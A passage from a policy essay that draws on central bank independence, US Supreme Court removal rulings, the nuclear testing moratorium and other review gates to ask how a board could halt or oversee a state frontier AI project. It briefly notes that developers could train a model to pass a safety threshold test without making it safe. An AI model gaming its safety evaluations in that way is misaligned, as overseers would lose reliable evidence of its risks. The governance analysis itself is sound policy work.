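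Data from sixteen countries cannot establish causation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* questions how economists score legal features. It also points out that the data combine years of fixed exchange rates, when most central banks had little freedom, with years of floating ones.

In the early 1990s, Adam Posen made a more damaging objection, that independent central banks and low inflation both come from political support for stable prices, especially from banks and other financial firms. When he accounted for how strongly each country's financial sector opposed inflation, independence no longer predicted how high inflation was. If he is right, copying Germany's central bank law would not have lowered inflation in a country that did not share Germany's dislike of it.

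Debelle and Fischer report that the link between legal independence and low inflation disappeared when the sample included poorer countries. Inflation was higher where governors changed often, which suggests that legal independence is a poor guide to who holds power. However, *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) later found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation across 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, especially in democracies.

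The effect of a law making a central bank independent may depend on how well the country already restrains its politicians. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argue in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that independence adds little where politicians already face strong limits, and that politicians who face almost none will ignore it. They found that inflation fell most in the countries between these extremes. Where the reform worked, government spending tended to rise, perhaps because politicians who had lost one way of pleasing voters turned to another.

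Debelle and Fischer also doubted that a country could get low inflation without losing output. In the early 1980s both the US and West Germany put their economies through recessions to bring prices under control. The US lost output worth 16.2% of a year's GDP and lowered inflation by 8.8 percentage points. Germany lost 21.2% for a fall of 6 points, almost twice as much output per point. If the Bundesbank's independence had made people expect low inflation, as the theory predicts, Germany should have lost less output per point than the US. Across the industrial countries, those with more independent central banks tended to lose more output in recessions.

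Electoral pressure was one of the main reasons for making central banks independent. Governments were tempted to let the economy overheat before elections, and Debelle thinks independence has helped to end this in rich countries, though he admits that his view rests mostly "on assertion, rather than empirical proof". Alpanda and Honig (2009) tested it across rich and developing countries. They found that central banks without independence loosened policy before elections in developing countries, but they found no such pattern in rich countries. Rich countries may therefore have little pre-election loosening for independence to prevent, or other institutions may already prevent it.

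Pressure can still do harm in a rich country with an independent bank. Thomas Drechsel (2024) collected records of personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's campaign for lower rates before the 1972 election to separate pressure from ordinary conversation. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises American prices by roughly 8% without raising output. The estimate relies heavily on one episode, but in that episode the Fed chair gave way even though Fed officials had long terms and protection from removal, and the Fed had its own income.

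### The Fed under pressure, 2025 and 2026

Since returning to office, Trump has pressed the Fed much more openly than Nixon did. His administration opened a criminal investigation of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies.

The Fed kept its rate between 4.25% and 4.5% until September 2025, then cut it by a quarter of a point at three meetings in a row, to between 3.5% and 3.75% (Federal Reserve, *FOMC Statement*, 2025). Nobody can say for certain how much of this was due to political pressure. Inflation was above target, which was a reason not to cut, but hiring had slowed. The voting record suggests that most members were not simply obeying. In October 2025, Stephen Miran, who had come to the Fed from a job as Trump's economic adviser, wanted a cut of half a point and was outvoted, while Jeffrey Schmid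 wanted no cut (Federal Reserve, 2025).

Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, replaced Powell in May 2026. By then inflation was climbing, partly because of the war with Iran. In July the committee voted 9–3 to hold the rate. The three dissenters, who wanted a rise (Federal Reserve, 2026), all ran regional reserve banks, so none had been appointed by a US president. In September the committee voted 12–0 to raise the rate to between 3.75% and 4%, reversing the last of the 2025 cuts.

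Trump said he had told Warsh beforehand to "do what you want", according to The Korea Times' *'In our lane'* (2026). He blamed the rate rise on a "hostile board", although Warsh had voted for it too. A committee vote gives a chair some protection, because a president angry about the result can blame the other members.

The Fed's rate-setting committee left the rate unchanged on 28 October, six days before the elections. Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, head of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another rise. Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that traders put the odds of a December rise at 86%.

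The Fed's September rate rise was a fairly easy test of its independence. Prices had risen about 3.6% in a year, inflation had exceeded the target for more than five years, and investors already expected the rise. Pao-Lin Tien, an economist quoted by The Korea Times, said it would have been very hard to argue for anything else. Only a rise made shortly before an election, and over which experts were split, would show how much pressure the Fed can withstand.

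### What research could borrow

Members of the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation, served long, staggered terms, as Federal Reserve governors do. The White House dismissed all of them in April 2026, whereas Fed governor Lisa Cook was still in office more than a year after Trump first tried to remove her. The science board's members had no protection from removal, and investors were not going to sell dollars because of their dismissal.

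A research funder cannot support itself as the Fed does either, because a central bank earns income as a by-product of issuing money and a research agency only spends. An endowment is the nearest equivalent, but it has the weakness seen in Sweden's foundations.

It would be easier for research funders to copy central banks' public record of decisions. When South Korea's government cut continuing projects in 2024, officials did not have to publish a reason for each cut. If a funding board had voted in public and named its dissenters, parliament could still have approved the cuts, but a minister's weak reasons would have been much more visible. Public voting suits research funding quite well because most grants are small and a board makes many of them every year.

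### What a pause could borrow

The public can usually tell within two or three years whether a central bank is failing, but it would take far longer to assess a board that judges frontier AI models. If each training run carried a 2% chance of a severe accident, there would still be about a 5% chance that 149 runs in a row would pass without one. At two runs a year, critics of a strict board would need about 75 years of safe runs to show with reasonable confidence that the risk per run was below 2%.

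Central banks also make small decisions often. The Fed's committee meets eight times a year and usually moves the rate by a quarter of a point or leaves it alone, so it can correct a mistake within months. A pause board might face one or two large decisions a year, each a national controversy, and would have little chance to build a reputation between them.

Markets give central banks a third kind of help, though less than their defenders suppose. In March 2021 the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the governor of his central bank two days after a rate rise. The lira fell by as much as 15% when trading resumed, but the Turkish public bore most of the harm from the market's reaction, and Erdoğan kept pushing rates down. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

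For AI, the market would probably reward political interference instead. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that companies benefiting directly from investment in AI infrastructure had done better than the rest of the stock market. If a board halted a large state project, its suppliers' shares would fall, and if the government overruled the board, they would recover the same day.

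The closest match to a pause board may be the part of a modern central bank that works to prevent financial crises, which are rare and hard to measure. Central banks have had this additional duty since the crash of 2008. Debelle noted that the goal has generally been left vague, because everyone agrees that 2008 was a disaster but not on what financial stability is. He doubted whether a central bank should be as free to pursue such a goal as an inflation target.

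The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee routinely decides every quarter how much extra capital banks must hold against a downturn. It has raised the requirement in good times, and cut it to zero in March 2020 as the pandemic reached Britain. An AI board could likewise vote every quarter on how much computing power the project may use for training, with zero as an option. It could then tighten the limit a little when worried, instead of having to choose between full approval and a confrontation. Quarterly votes have proved workable for the committee, but nobody knows whether they have prevented a crisis.

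A published threshold would partly make up for the missing measure. The law could state, for example, that training stops if a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus in a specified test. Managers and the public would then know in advance what triggers a halt, and a government that ignored a halt would have to explain why. But a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and managers could train a model to pass the test without making the model safe. A government could also follow New Zealand's example and rewrite the threshold instead of overruling the board. Changes to the threshold should therefore take effect only after a delay and never apply to a model that has already failed.

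The wording of a threshold matters too. In August 2026 Warsh said the Fed's committee had to be confident that underlying inflation was returning to target clearly and fast enough, a standard he repeated in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). In September the committee was not confident, so it raised the rate. The standard contained no number, but it settled what would happen if the members were unsure. An AI board could use the same form and allow training only if members are confident that the next model is safe to train.

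Regular votes would also help. If the board votes on a fixed date every month, members have to put their names to a decision to let the project continue, just as they would to a halt, and a halt looks less like an ambush. The dates should not depend on the project's progress or the government's wishes. Once a halt is in force, however, every vote gives ministers another chance to lobby for an end to it, so the law could require more votes to lift a halt than to keep one.

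## Can an independent board still be created in law?

A board that votes in public on fixed dates restrains a president only if he cannot dismiss the members who vote against him. For about ninety years, the US Congress could protect board members from such dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for most agencies but confirmed it for the Federal Reserve.

### The end of removal protection for most agencies

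The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities, and Slaughter sued.

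She had a strong precedent in *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed another FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over politics. After Humphrey died, his estate sued for his pay, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1935. The justices reasoned that the FTC did work like that of a legislature or a court and had no executive power, so Congress could protect its members from such dismissals.

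The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. The president needs subordinates to do this, and Roberts argued that the president can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts read the first Congress as having accepted this in 1789, and the Court accepted it in 1926 in a case about a postmaster. Today's FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so its commissioners use the president's power and he may remove them.

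Slaughter had proposed that courts allow removal protection whenever Congress had reasonable grounds for it. Roberts replied that Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department away from the president.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that Congress had built dozens of agencies in reliance on the 1935 decision and could not easily take their powers back, because a president would veto the attempt. She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can dismiss every board member from the other party, even if the law reserves seats for both parties, and can remove a member before a seven-year term ends.

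Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, was also uneasy that the president now controls all of these agencies' powers to write rules and decide cases, which Congress had granted partly because it expected the agencies to be independent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of boards at will.

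### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she fought her dismissal. The law lets a president remove governors only "for cause". The Court held that judges may review the president's reasons, that the cause must be substantial, and that a governor must first get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A social media post telling Cook to resign was not enough. The president may try again to remove her with a proper procedure, and the justices did not decide whether the alleged mortgage fraud would justify removal.

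The justices decided that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional. Roberts relied on the two national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of their directors, and the president appointed only five of the second bank's 25. Roberts argued that the founders had deliberately kept control of money away from the president and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

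Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in the FTC case, found the two decisions in "serious tension". Under the FTC decision, any agency that enforces a law against private parties has executive power and must answer to the president. The Federal Reserve writes rules for banks and can fine them. She asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout", and objected that neither side had argued the point, since the government had accepted the Fed's protection.

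Her objection is hard to answer. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, so they are weak precedents for the Fed. Still, the Fed's protection is safer than a 5–4 vote suggests, because only Thomas concluded that it was unconstitutional. The other three dissenters thought the Court should not have reached the question.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for settling the question of the Fed's independence: doubt about it could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. An AI board could not use either argument, because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor and investors in AI companies might welcome its defeat. Congress could not safely place AI oversight inside the Fed either, because the Supreme Court warned that it was not approving new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

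### Which bodies might still qualify?

The Court did not define executive power, and it expressly left some kinds of office for later cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the justices may look for founding-era precedents when they consider further exceptions.

| Body | Can the law shield its members from the president? | What it could do about a state AI project |
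|---|---|---|
| Regulator that issues licences or orders | Almost certainly not | Halt it, until the president replaces the members |
| Board that only investigates and advises | Possibly | Inspect, publish and recommend |
| Specialised court, such as the Tax Court | Undecided | Rule on disputes that somebody brings |
| Office of Congress, such as GAO | Yes | Inspect and report to Congress |
| Ordinary federal court | Yes, its judges have life tenure | Enforce a statute, if somebody is entitled to sue |

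The table shows that a body loses its protection if it can give orders, so a protected body can mostly just report. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him, but the Supreme Court decided in 1986 that, because Congress has this removal power, he may not carry out the laws.

Unlike the FTC, a board over a state AI project would give orders to other officials, not to private companies, so a lawyer could argue that the new rule does not cover it. The argument would probably fail, because a board that can halt the president's own programme interferes with him more directly than one that fines a retailer. If the project were military, even the dissenters might not support the board, because Sotomayor accepted that the Supreme Court could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out his functions in war or foreign affairs.

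### How the White House emptied the National Science Board

The dismissal of the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation, shows that long, staggered terms offer little protection on their own. Members serve six-year terms, but on 24 April 2026 all 22 received an email ending their appointments immediately. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported that the email gave no reason.

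The White House later cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about patent judges. The Senate had not confirmed those judges, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions, so the Court let the director of the patent office review them. Science board members have not needed Senate confirmation since 2011, when Congress dropped the requirement for many posts to save time (Taylor, 2026, *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows*).

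The board's duties include approving some of the foundation's programmes and awards, which raises a real legal question, but dismissing the members does not answer it. Jeff Powell, a constitutional lawyer at Duke University, told NPR that there was "a puzzling disconnect" between the dismissals and the explanation for them, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026). House Science Committee Democrats (2026) called the legal reason a sham and noted that, taken at face value, it would also prevent the president from refilling the seats. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, told Taylor that the board already knew of the ruling and had been careful to describe its positions as recommendations.

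Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, offered the simpler defence that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the priorities of the executive and Congress. This is close to Roberts's reasoning about the FTC, and would have been a more honest reason to give.

The board had lost much of its influence before its members were dismissed. One of its legal duties is to approve the foundation's budget, but several members told Scientific American that the White House budget office had told the foundation's leaders not to share spending details with the board. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, another dismissed member, agreed with critics that the board should have spoken up earlier.

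Only Congress can abolish the board, but the president did not need to. The Senate has had more effect on who runs the foundation. On 18 November 2026 a committee called off its vote on Jim O'Neill, the president's nominee for director. SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, thought O'Neill had not done enough to defend science as a health official. The Senate can block a president's nominee but cannot reinstate someone he has dismissed.

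### Two models from nuclear safety

The United States has two boards for nuclear safety, and they fall on opposite sides of the Court's line.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors and can order them to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for about two years after inspectors learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. An AI regulator with the same powers could refuse to let a training run begin. But the commission writes rules and gives orders to companies, much as the FTC does, and Sotomayor named it among the agencies that the president is now likely to control. Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause in June 2025, before the ruling.

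The commission mostly does not license the government's own nuclear weapons plants. After serious safety failures at several of them, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The five-seat board can inspect the plants but cannot order one to stop. It makes recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one and explain any rejection. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the president.

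The board is the closest American precedent for outside supervision of a secret state programme, but Congress gave it no power to halt anything. That weakness might now help the board, which could argue that it has no executive power and that Congress may therefore protect its members from removal. The argument has not reached the Supreme Court.

Officials have found other ways to weaken the board. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and documents, and Congress had to strengthen the board's rights by law the following year. During 2025, vacancies left the board without the three-member quorum it needs to make formal decisions. A president can therefore prevent the board from issuing recommendations by leaving seats empty.

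### Substitutes for removal protection

Congress can still decide how a board votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules, whose wording matters a great deal. Suppose an AI board has five seats, at most three of them for the president's party, and each new training run needs the board's approval. If the law requires the consent of four-fifths of the members in office, the president can dismiss the two members from outside his party and win approval by three votes to none. If it requires four votes, the remaining three members cannot approve a run until the Senate confirms at least one more.

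Federal law generally does not let presidents appoint temporary members to boards of this kind, though they can make some appointments while the Senate is in a long recess. A Senate that supports the president could also confirm four people who will do what he wants. The rule works only if the project needs the board's approval to continue, because an empty board cannot vote to halt it.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has proposed an AI commission whose independence would rely on dedicated funding, binding standards for its decisions, and a public promise by the president to respect that independence. It would not depend on legal limits on the president's power to fire its members.

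Custom has protected some agencies for decades, so a promise may offer some protection. Gorsuch noted that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were independent in practice, though the law gives them no formal protection from dismissal. A promise is stronger if the administration makes it a formal regulation. After President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox dismissed in 1973, public outcry forced him to accept a successor, Leon Jaworski, whom he could not remove without consulting congressional leaders. Jaworski went to court for Nixon's tapes, and in 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulation bound the executive as long as it remained in force. Nixon could have had it revoked, but only openly and with serious political damage. A new president who had never made the promise could revoke such a regulation with much less damage.

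Dedicated funding gives an agency little protection if the president controls the people who run it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not vote on its funding each year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

Binding standards look more promising because courts can enforce them against an unwilling official. A 1960 law forbids the Food and Drug Administration to approve a colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In January 2025 the agency withdrew its approval of a red food dye on that ground, although it did not think the dye dangerous to people at normal doses. The president can dismiss the agency's head at will, but the law left the agency no discretion. Congress could similarly forbid any official to approve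 a training run if the previous model had failed a stated test.

For a state AI project, it would be hard to bring a case under the standard. Consumer groups had petitioned the agency about the dye, and the animal studies were public. The results of a classified safety test would be secret, and judges often dismiss cases when the government claims that a trial would reveal military secrets. A law of this kind would need to name someone with access to the results and the right to sue.

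State governments offer another route, since the president cannot dismiss a state's officials. States can regulate companies, but since 1819 the Supreme Court has barred them from controlling federal operations unless Congress agrees. Congress has agreed to this for hazardous waste, and in 2014 New Mexico imposed penalties of more than $54 million on the Energy Department after a radioactive leak at an underground store for waste from nuclear weapons work. But the president may exempt a site for a year at a time if he finds that doing so is in the country's "paramount interest". Bill Clinton exempted a secret air force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, in 1995, and his successors renewed the exemption. Congress would almost certainly want a similar exception for a state AI project, and a president would have strong reasons to use it.

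Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would have standards written by a private body modelled on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules. Because that board is private, no president can dismiss its members. Its rules bind listed companies because the SEC recognises them, and those companies fund the board through a compulsory fee.

Even so, politicians can influence such a body. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress threatened to change the law unless the accounting board relaxed its rules on valuing troubled assets, and the board relaxed them three weeks later. For a state AI project, a private body could define which test results are too dangerous, which would make it harder for a president to rewrite the definition quietly. The body could not order the project to halt, because that would put executive power in private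 hands. An official would have to apply the standard, and the president could replace that official.

### Protection in other countries

The difficulty in the United States is that the Constitution places executive power in one person. Britain's Parliament faces no such limit and can give a board any protection, but it can also repeal that protection by a simple majority, including ARIA's ten-year guarantee.

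British governments have tried to bind themselves more tightly. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to call an early election. Boris Johnson failed three times to reach that number in the autumn of 2019. His government then introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the Act and needed only an ordinary majority. The Commons passed it in a day. An ordinary majority could likewise bypass a British law requiring a two-thirds vote to restart a halted AI project.

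Statutory protection might still be worth having. A minister who wanted to remove it would need to get a bill through both Houses, defend the bill in debate and perhaps face a rebellion in his own party. A government with a large majority could do this in a week or two, but it would have to do so publicly.

The European Central Bank has far stronger protection, because its independence rests on a treaty that the European Union can change only if all 27 members agree. The treaty forbids governments to give the bank instructions. They can dismiss the governor of a national central bank only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and the governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 Latvia barred its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a corruption investigation. The court annulled the decision the next year because Latvia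 had not provided enough evidence of misconduct, a remedy that American courts could not give an FTC commissioner today.

Such a treaty works because each government has an interest in holding the others to it. Countries that use the euro, for example, do not want one member's politicians to control their shared interest rate. A country building frontier AI alone has no partners with a comparable stake, but several countries building it together could put a pause board into their founding treaty. American participation would be less secure, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had the power to do so.

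## Can a statute force a programme to stop for review?

A president can remove all of a board's members, but a law can stop a programme without relying on a board. Congress halted American nuclear tests in 1992, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. The usual legal device is a review gate, which a programme may not pass until a named body has examined specified evidence and approved.

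Review gates differ in six ways. Each has a trigger, the event or date that closes it. The law has to state what evidence would reopen the gate and who judges that evidence. The default determines whether the programme continues or stops if nobody decides. Someone may have the power to override the gate, and the gate may expire on a set date. The default can matter as much as who decides, although arguments about gates tend to focus on the latter.

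### The halt to American nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests by decree in August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986, but pressure from his military then forced him to resume, as Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) recounts.

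In 1992 Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell added a halt on American nuclear testing to the annual energy and water spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt, but the bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, and a presidential election was a month away, so he signed it on 2 October. Congress cancelled the collider a year later, after spending about $2 billion on it, but the testing halt remained in force.

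The amendment worked in stages (Congressional Research Service, 2002). It banned all tests until July 1993. From then until the end of September 1996, the government could conduct up to 15 tests to check that its weapons were safe and reliable, but only after the president had reported his plans to Congress and given it 90 days to object. After 30 September 1996, the amendment banned underground tests unless a foreign state tested after that date.

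Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. In July 1993 he extended the halt to September 1994, provided that no other nation tested. He accepted that more tests would improve safety somewhat, but thought the harm from encouraging other countries to test would outweigh this benefit (Clinton 1993, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). China tested three months later. The White House (1993) told the Energy Department to prepare to test in 1994, but Clinton extended the halt again. In January 1995 he promised to keep it until a treaty banning all nuclear explosions came into force. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Clinton Softens Stance On Nuclear Testing Ban* described this as a concession to win other countries' support for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

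The test-ban treaty has never come into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The statute's ban ended under its own terms when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Since then, only presidential policy has kept the United States from testing underground, though a 1974 treaty limits the size of the explosions. Two Democratic and two Republican presidents have continued the policy.

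### Why the halt lasted without a law

Part of the explanation is that Clinton gave the weapons laboratories, which had long resisted a test ban, other well-funded work that the ban itself justified. His directive, *U.S. Policy on Stockpile Stewardship Under an Extended Moratorium*, set up a programme to maintain the weapons without exploding them. Scientists now rely on supercomputers, lasers, data from old tests and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had conducted 34 of these experiments by May 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, asked for $4.2 billion for this kind of research and engineering in 2026.

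The government also reviews every year whether it needs to resume nuclear testing. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the general or admiral in charge of nuclear forces assess the weapons for the president and Congress, a practice Congress wrote into law in 2002. Rusten (2026) reports in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no scientific, technical or military need to resume testing. The review changes nothing unless somebody says that a test is necessary, and a laboratory director who said so would be admitting that the expensive substitute for testing had failed.

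Resuming tests would also take time. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order, so an order in the second half of a term might fall to the next president to carry out. Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to important rules to take effect only after two years, and the state of the test site creates a similar delay. But a president could shorten it by declaring a national emergency and waiving the safety and environmental rules that account for much of the wait. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* cites a 2011 Energy Department estimate that a small test for political reasons might take only six to ten months.

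National interest may matter more than any of this. The United States has conducted more nuclear tests than any other country and has better computers, so its rivals would learn more from a new round of testing. The halt would have been much harder to keep if American generals had thought it was helping China.

### Trump's call to resume

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons immediately, "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days the energy secretary said this did not mean nuclear explosions. Republic World (2026) reported that in March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, told senators the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out full-scale underground tests. NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion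 in Nevada on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' tests.

Supporters of testing argue that the halt has become one-sided. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) collects official claims that Russia and China have broken their own moratoria with secret explosions. In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell what caused them. Its network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller.

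The dispute exposes a flaw in the 1992 law that would matter even if its ban were still in force. A foreign test ends the ban, but the law does not specify who decides whether one has happened. A president who wanted to test could cite intelligence about a secret explosion that outsiders could not check.

Congress could have restored the ban in December 2025, soon after Trump's post, when it moved the provision to another part of federal law. But the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still counts foreign tests from 30 September 1996. Moving that date past North Korea's 2017 test would have revived the ban, since no country has openly tested since then. The U.S. Senate's *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), a bill introduced in November 2025, would have reset the date and required Congress to approve a resumption of testing.

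The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes requiring the head of NNSA to certify publicly, before each test, that computer simulation could not answer the question behind it and that the answer was worth ending the halt on testing. The president appoints the head of NNSA, so this would not stop a determined president. The requirement would still make a test done for show awkward, because an official would have to sign a technical justification that the laboratories' yearly reports contradicted.

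Public opinion probably restrains a president more than the statute does. The Arms Control Association cites a 2024 University of Maryland survey in which 75% of Americans supported the worldwide halt to nuclear testing, and Nevada's legislature voted unanimously in May 2025 to support keeping the American moratorium.

### Weapons that cost too much

The Nunn-McCurdy law of 1982 should, on paper, end many more programmes. It covers the Pentagon's largest weapons purchases. The Pentagon must tell Congress when a weapon's cost per unit rises 15% above its current official estimate, or 30% above its original one. At 25% or 50% the breach is "critical". Since 2009 the defence secretary has had to terminate any programme with a critical breach unless, within 60 days, he certifies in writing that:

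- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would do the job;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further costs.

Defence secretaries nearly always certify. GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes between 1997 and early 2011, including smaller breaches that did not require a certificate. Only a few programmes ended. The Pentagon cancelled a naval missile defence system in 2001, after its unit cost had risen by more than half, and an army scout helicopter in 2008. In 2009 it cancelled a new fleet of presidential helicopters, after President Obama had said that his existing helicopter seemed perfectly adequate.

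The Sentinel missile, which is meant to replace the land-based part of the American nuclear arsenal, is a typical case. The air force reported a critical breach in January 2024. In July the Pentagon put the cost at $140.9 billion, 81% above its 2020 estimate, and certified the programme. Officials said they knew about the cost but thought not replacing the old missiles was riskier.

The department also used to avoid breaches by raising a programme's official estimate and measuring overruns from the new figure, until Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in 2006. Even now, a programme that survives a critical breach gets a new baseline.

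The forced review still has some effect. Before certifying a programme, officials must find out why its costs rose, and a certified programme normally loses its approval for the current stage and has to earn it again. Sentinel had to restructure, which delayed it by several years. But termination by default has not been much of a threat, because the official who can prevent it by signing a certification runs the department that wants the weapon.

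### Pauses by executive order

American officials have twice paused funding for experiments that might make viruses or bacteria more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In the summer of 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals, and asked scientists to stop existing work voluntarily.

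NIH initially halted 21 projects, then exempted 10 because an agency head could make exceptions for urgent public health or security reasons. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a review of individual projects. Few projects reached that review, partly because the agency that funded the research also decided which proposals to refer.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension and gave his officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. By July NIH had identified more than 40 projects that the suspension might cover, some of them on tuberculosis. The suspension was to last until the new policy was ready, so it continued when officials missed the September deadline.

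Neither pause needed a vote in Congress. A president can start a pause within weeks of an accident, before the public loses interest, whereas Congress might take years. A president can end one just as quickly, but the first pause lasted more than three years and continued under a president of the other party. Like the nuclear halt, it stayed in place by default, and the scientists who wanted it lifted were few and had little influence over voters. A pause that idled a large industry would have faced much more pressure to end.

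### Britain's 14-day limit

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 sets a limit on embryo research that the licensing regulator cannot extend. Scientists may not keep a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first visible sign of the body's future axis), whichever comes first. Breaking the rule can mean up to ten years in prison.

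A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984. Biologists could argue about when an embryo starts to matter morally, but a limit set in days is easy to apply. MPs voted on embryo research according to conscience, not party instructions, so the limit did not become one party's policy for another to undo. It has remained in force through every change of government since.

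The timing also helped. In 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for 14 days, so no laboratory had to stop work because of the limit. It first constrained research in 2016, when researchers in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. By then the rule was about 25 years old and much of the public trusted it.

A fixed number is hard to adjust when science changes. In late 2024 the regulator recommended a 28-day limit, which might help researchers explain early miscarriages, but only Parliament can change the Act. Scientists have also built embryo-like structures from stem cells. The Act does not clearly cover this work, which a voluntary code now governs. A law with a simple trigger is hard to evade for the work it covers, but researchers may develop something that its definitions miss.

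| | US nuclear tests | Nunn-McCurdy, critical breach | US pathogen pauses | UK embryo limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date in the statute | Unit cost 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original | A White House decision | Day 14, or the primitive streak if earlier |
| Evidence for going on | A foreign test | Five written findings | A new policy on risk | None would be enough |
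| Who decides | The law names nobody | Defence secretary | White House and funding agencies | Nobody |
| If nobody decides | Testing stays banned | The programme ends | The pause continues | The experiment stops |
| Override | A new law | A new law | Exemptions by agency heads | A new Act |
| End date | None, but the first foreign test ended the ban | None | When officials adopt the new policy | None |

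### What happens when nobody decides

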